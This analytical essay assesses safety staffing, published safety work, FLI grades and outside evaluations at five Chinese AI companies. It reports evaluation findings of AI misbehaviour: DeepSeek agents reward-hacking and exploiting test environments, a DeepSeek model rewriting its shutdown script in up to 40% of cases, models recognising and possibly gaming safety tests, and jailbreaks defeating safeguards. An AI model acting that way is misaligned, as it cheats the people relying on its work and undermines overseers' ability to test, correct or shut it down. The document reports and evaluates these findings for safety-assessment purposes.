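None of the five companies is known to have published a risk framework. The Future of Life Institute confirms this for Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but it didn't assess ByteDance or Moonshot. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, which makes the excuse that setting standards is the government's job a little weaker. AI Frontiers reports that they also published an analysis of the risks from Chinese and foreign models. Publishing on these risks is clearly not forbidden in China, but Shanghai AI Lab has state backing, and a private company might still worry about going first.

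### Counting papers across China

Concordia AI's annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*, counts research papers on frontier AI safety and identifies the groups that write most of them. The 2026 edition found 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 a month.

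The increase is probably real, but the numbers aren't fully comparable. The 2024 figure is a six-month average, while the later ones are for particular months, and researchers post more papers around conference deadlines. The count also depends on what qualifies as safety research. The 2024 edition included work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. Concordia has also counted reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a company could add to the total with a paper that it regards as ordinary model training.

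Little of this growth can be credited to companies. Of the 28 key research groups in the 2026 edition, 20 were at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, which co-authored about one paper in ten, is presumably another of the 28. That would leave at most seven groups for Chinese companies and other institutes combined, and several of those companies are outside the five covered here.

The national total of safety papers is therefore a poor guide to how many safety researchers companies employ. In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, cited by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argues that independent safety researchers in China have few established full-time jobs open to them. If students and academics write most of the papers, output can keep rising without companies employing more safety researchers. That growth does give companies more people to hire when they want them.

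### Safety measures without a known team behind them

In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered safety measures at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu that nothing in the companies' known job advertisements had indicated.

DeepSeek took steps to reduce reward hacking by its agents. This is alignment work, but it is also ordinary quality control, since customers won't pay for an agent that cheats. DeepSeek could easily have given the job to the people who train its agents, and they might not describe themselves as safety researchers.

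An outside test suggests that the problem persisted in at least one version. In November, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reported that the model sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited flaws in the test environment. Few of the tests had an exact shortcut, but Concordia thought the tendency deserved attention. DeepSeek's countermeasures may have only partly worked, or may have come too late for that version.

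Moonshot's limits on hacking followed a poor result in a government test. The company released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it available for anyone to download by 27 July. The British and American government testing bodies produced the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Callahan (2026) reports for the news site Forkast that the assessment, published on 23 July, found that K3's safeguards had failed to prevent offensive cyber use. Moonshot still released the model for download, and in October it announced its changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

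Removing cyber-related data from training suits an open-weight model better than adding a filter to Moonshot's own service, because a downloaded copy of the model doesn't include the filter. The timing suggests the test influenced Moonshot, though the company could have planned the change earlier. Three months is very little time to recruit a safety team and have it change a model's training, so Moonshot probably relied on people it already employed.

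Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. The model was nearly as good at hacking as American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu presented the model as a help to defenders and opened a site for disclosing software flaws. The company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 with high or critical severity.

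GLM-5.3's staged release is the best sign so far that someone at Zhipu can delay a release, because someone had to decide to hold part of it back, and Zhipu's description of its committees gives no example of a delay. It isn't proof, because AI companies also stage releases for commercial reasons, such as selling access to a model for a few weeks before giving it away. Axios viewed the broader trend less favourably, reporting that Chinese developers were pressing ahead with cyber-capable open models while some American ones slowed down. Unlike the other two companies, Zhipu has a disclosed safety team, although nothing public connects the Safety Center with the decision to stage the release.

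The searches did not reach the companies' own technical accounts of these measures, so the number of people involved is unknown. The work could have taken a few engineers several weeks or a larger group several months.

### DeepSeek's missing tests and failing grade

DeepSeek's record looks much worse for V3.2, an open-weight model it released in December 2025. Transformer pointed out that the model's accompanying document did not mention any pre-release safety tests. It called skipping such tests extremely irresponsible, but accepted that DeepSeek might have done them privately and that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous.

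Transformer's main argument is that a test of an open-weight model has to come before the release to be of much use. A developer that keeps control of its model can add safeguards later or ban abusive users. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't recall it, and users can easily strip out its safeguards.

The *Nature* paper makes private testing of V3.2 more plausible, since DeepSeek had shown three months earlier that it could test a model's safety. It also makes the lack of published results for V3.2 harder to excuse, because publishing a similar set would have taken little extra work.

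By November 2026 DeepSeek had gone further and commissioned Concordia's assessment. This addresses part of Transformer's criticism, because an outside organisation tested the model for severe risks and published the results. But "0813" appears to be the version's date. If so, the assessment came out 15 weeks later, too late to inform the release decision unless DeepSeek saw earlier results privately.

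DeepSeek also does poorly in the Future of Life Institute's overall grades. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 4.3 and include Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, for comparison.

| | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade, December 2025 | D | D- | D | C+ |
| Overall grade, summer 2026 | D- | D- | F | C+ |
| Overall score, summer 2026 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 2.66 |
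| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

Most of these grades depend on what a company has published or told the institute. "Current harms" is a partial exception, because it includes outside benchmarks of how models behave. Zhipu and Alibaba got their best grades in this category, both above Meta's D-. Their models seem to behave somewhat better than their documentation suggests.

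DeepSeek's F is good evidence of poor disclosure but weaker evidence of poor practice. DeepSeek did not answer the questionnaire, so the reviewers had no private tests to credit, and Concordia's assessment came out months after the institute's cut-off for evidence. But DeepSeek had every opportunity to describe its safety work and chose not to. Bias against Chinese companies alone cannot explain the F, because xAI and the French developer Mistral also failed.

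### Testing the models themselves

Outside tests provide a third check, because they measure how a model behaves regardless of who worked on it. Concordia AI runs such tests through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes an earlier edition, which followed 15 developers worldwide and covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform applies the same tests to different companies' models over time, which the companies' own reports don't do.

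In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The two reports are compatible because a more capable model can pose more risk even if it refuses more requests. Concordia had also launched a second version of the platform in July, so changes to the tests may explain part of the increase. These are industry-wide trends, so they can't be used to rank the five companies' safety efforts.

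Concordia's commissioned assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 is much more detailed. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests. Concordia and DeepSeek agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. These terms protect the results fairly well, although a company that expects a bad result can choose not to commission a test.

Concordia judged the model's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and could help with tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

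Its safeguards were weaker. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails around the model recovered 18 to 47 points, but someone who downloads the model can run it without them. In tests of resistance to shutdown, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

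Concordia also found that safety had improved substantially since the version labelled 0424. If both labels are dates, DeepSeek made the improvement in less than four months, and its June recruitment drive, which included no known safety job, fell midway through that period. This is some of the best evidence that people at DeepSeek do safety work under other job titles, though some of the improvement could have come from general training in following instructions.

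Chinese models look worse in American government tests. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had published five reports on them since January 2025, according to Just Security, an American law and policy site. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The American government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but researchers elsewhere can repeat such tests on an open-weight model. CAISI has also assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.2. In China, CAICT invited companies to register for a first batch of safety assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI. Results from companies that volunteer may look better than the industry average.

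None of these tests can show how many safety staff a company has. Just Security accuses Chinese developers of distilling American models, and a model trained on another model's answers can also pick up the other model's refusals, so a company could get a fairly well-behaved model with hardly any safety staff. Conversely, a good safety team can find a serious problem and managers can release the model anyway.

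Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Concordia often saw signs of this in DeepSeek's model on two well-known benchmarks, including the one for shutdown resistance. The true rate could therefore be higher than 40% if the model was behaving well for the testers, or lower if it treated an artificial scenario as a game. Western models also recognise tests. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% on a measure of test recognition, the highest of any model in that study. But Clement Neo, co-founder of Neo Research, argued that Western developers had invested heavily in research on the problem while Chinese ones had concentrated on capabilities.

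### Placing the five companies

The table below sets a low bar for both staffing signals and published work. A disclosed or reported safety team counts as a staffing signal, as does a job posting for alignment or frontier-risk work. Published work includes test results and documented safety measures, even minor ones, but not outside tests that the company didn't commission.

| | Published safety work | No known published safety work |
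|---|---|---|
| **Staffing signal** | Alibaba, Zhipu | ByteDance |
| **No known staffing signal** | DeepSeek, Moonshot | None of the five |

Two publications, Qwen3Guard and the DAMO paper, are fairly strong evidence of safety work at Alibaba. The staffing evidence is weaker because it comes mainly from the Future of Life Institute's brief description of work in the Qwen team and the security team.

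Zhipu has a stronger staffing signal, a team with a minimum size, but its published work is less substantial and consists mainly of benchmark scores and the handling of GLM-5.3.

ByteDance has a named department head, a reporting line and a detailed posting. Its place on the right of the table is provisional, because the department was less than two months old at the start of December and a closer search of Seed's papers might turn up earlier work.

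DeepSeek belongs on the left because of the R1 results, the work on reward hacking and the commissioned assessment. Judging the company by V3.2 alone would have put it in the empty corner. Moonshot belongs beside DeepSeek because it limited Kimi's hacking ability and red-teamed K2. Less is known about Moonshot's hiring, however, so "no known staffing signal" is more likely to reflect missing information for Moonshot than for DeepSeek.

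Stricter criteria would change the table almost completely. If only a published risk framework counted as published work, all five companies would be in the right column, as far as outsiders can tell. If only a team known to work on alignment or frontier risks counted as a staffing signal, Zhipu would move to the bottom row because it describes its Safety Center's work as product safety, and Alibaba would probably move there too. ByteDance would then be the only company in the top row.

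When staffing signals and published work conflict on whether a company does any safety work, the published work should count for more, as long as outsiders can check it. DeepSeek's published safety work on R1 and V4 outweighs the lack of safety jobs in its advertisements because somebody must have done that work, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek has a safety team.

Staffing signals deserve more weight as evidence of what a company is likely to do next. It would be unfair to fault ByteDance's department for publishing no papers in its first two months. If it has published nothing by the end of 2027 and no outside tester reports working with it, that absence of evidence should count for more than the recruitment notice.

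On the safety of a particular model, a good outside test should override both staffing signals and publications. Kimi K3's users needed to know that its safeguards had failed, and a long list of safety researchers at Moonshot would not have made the model safer to release.
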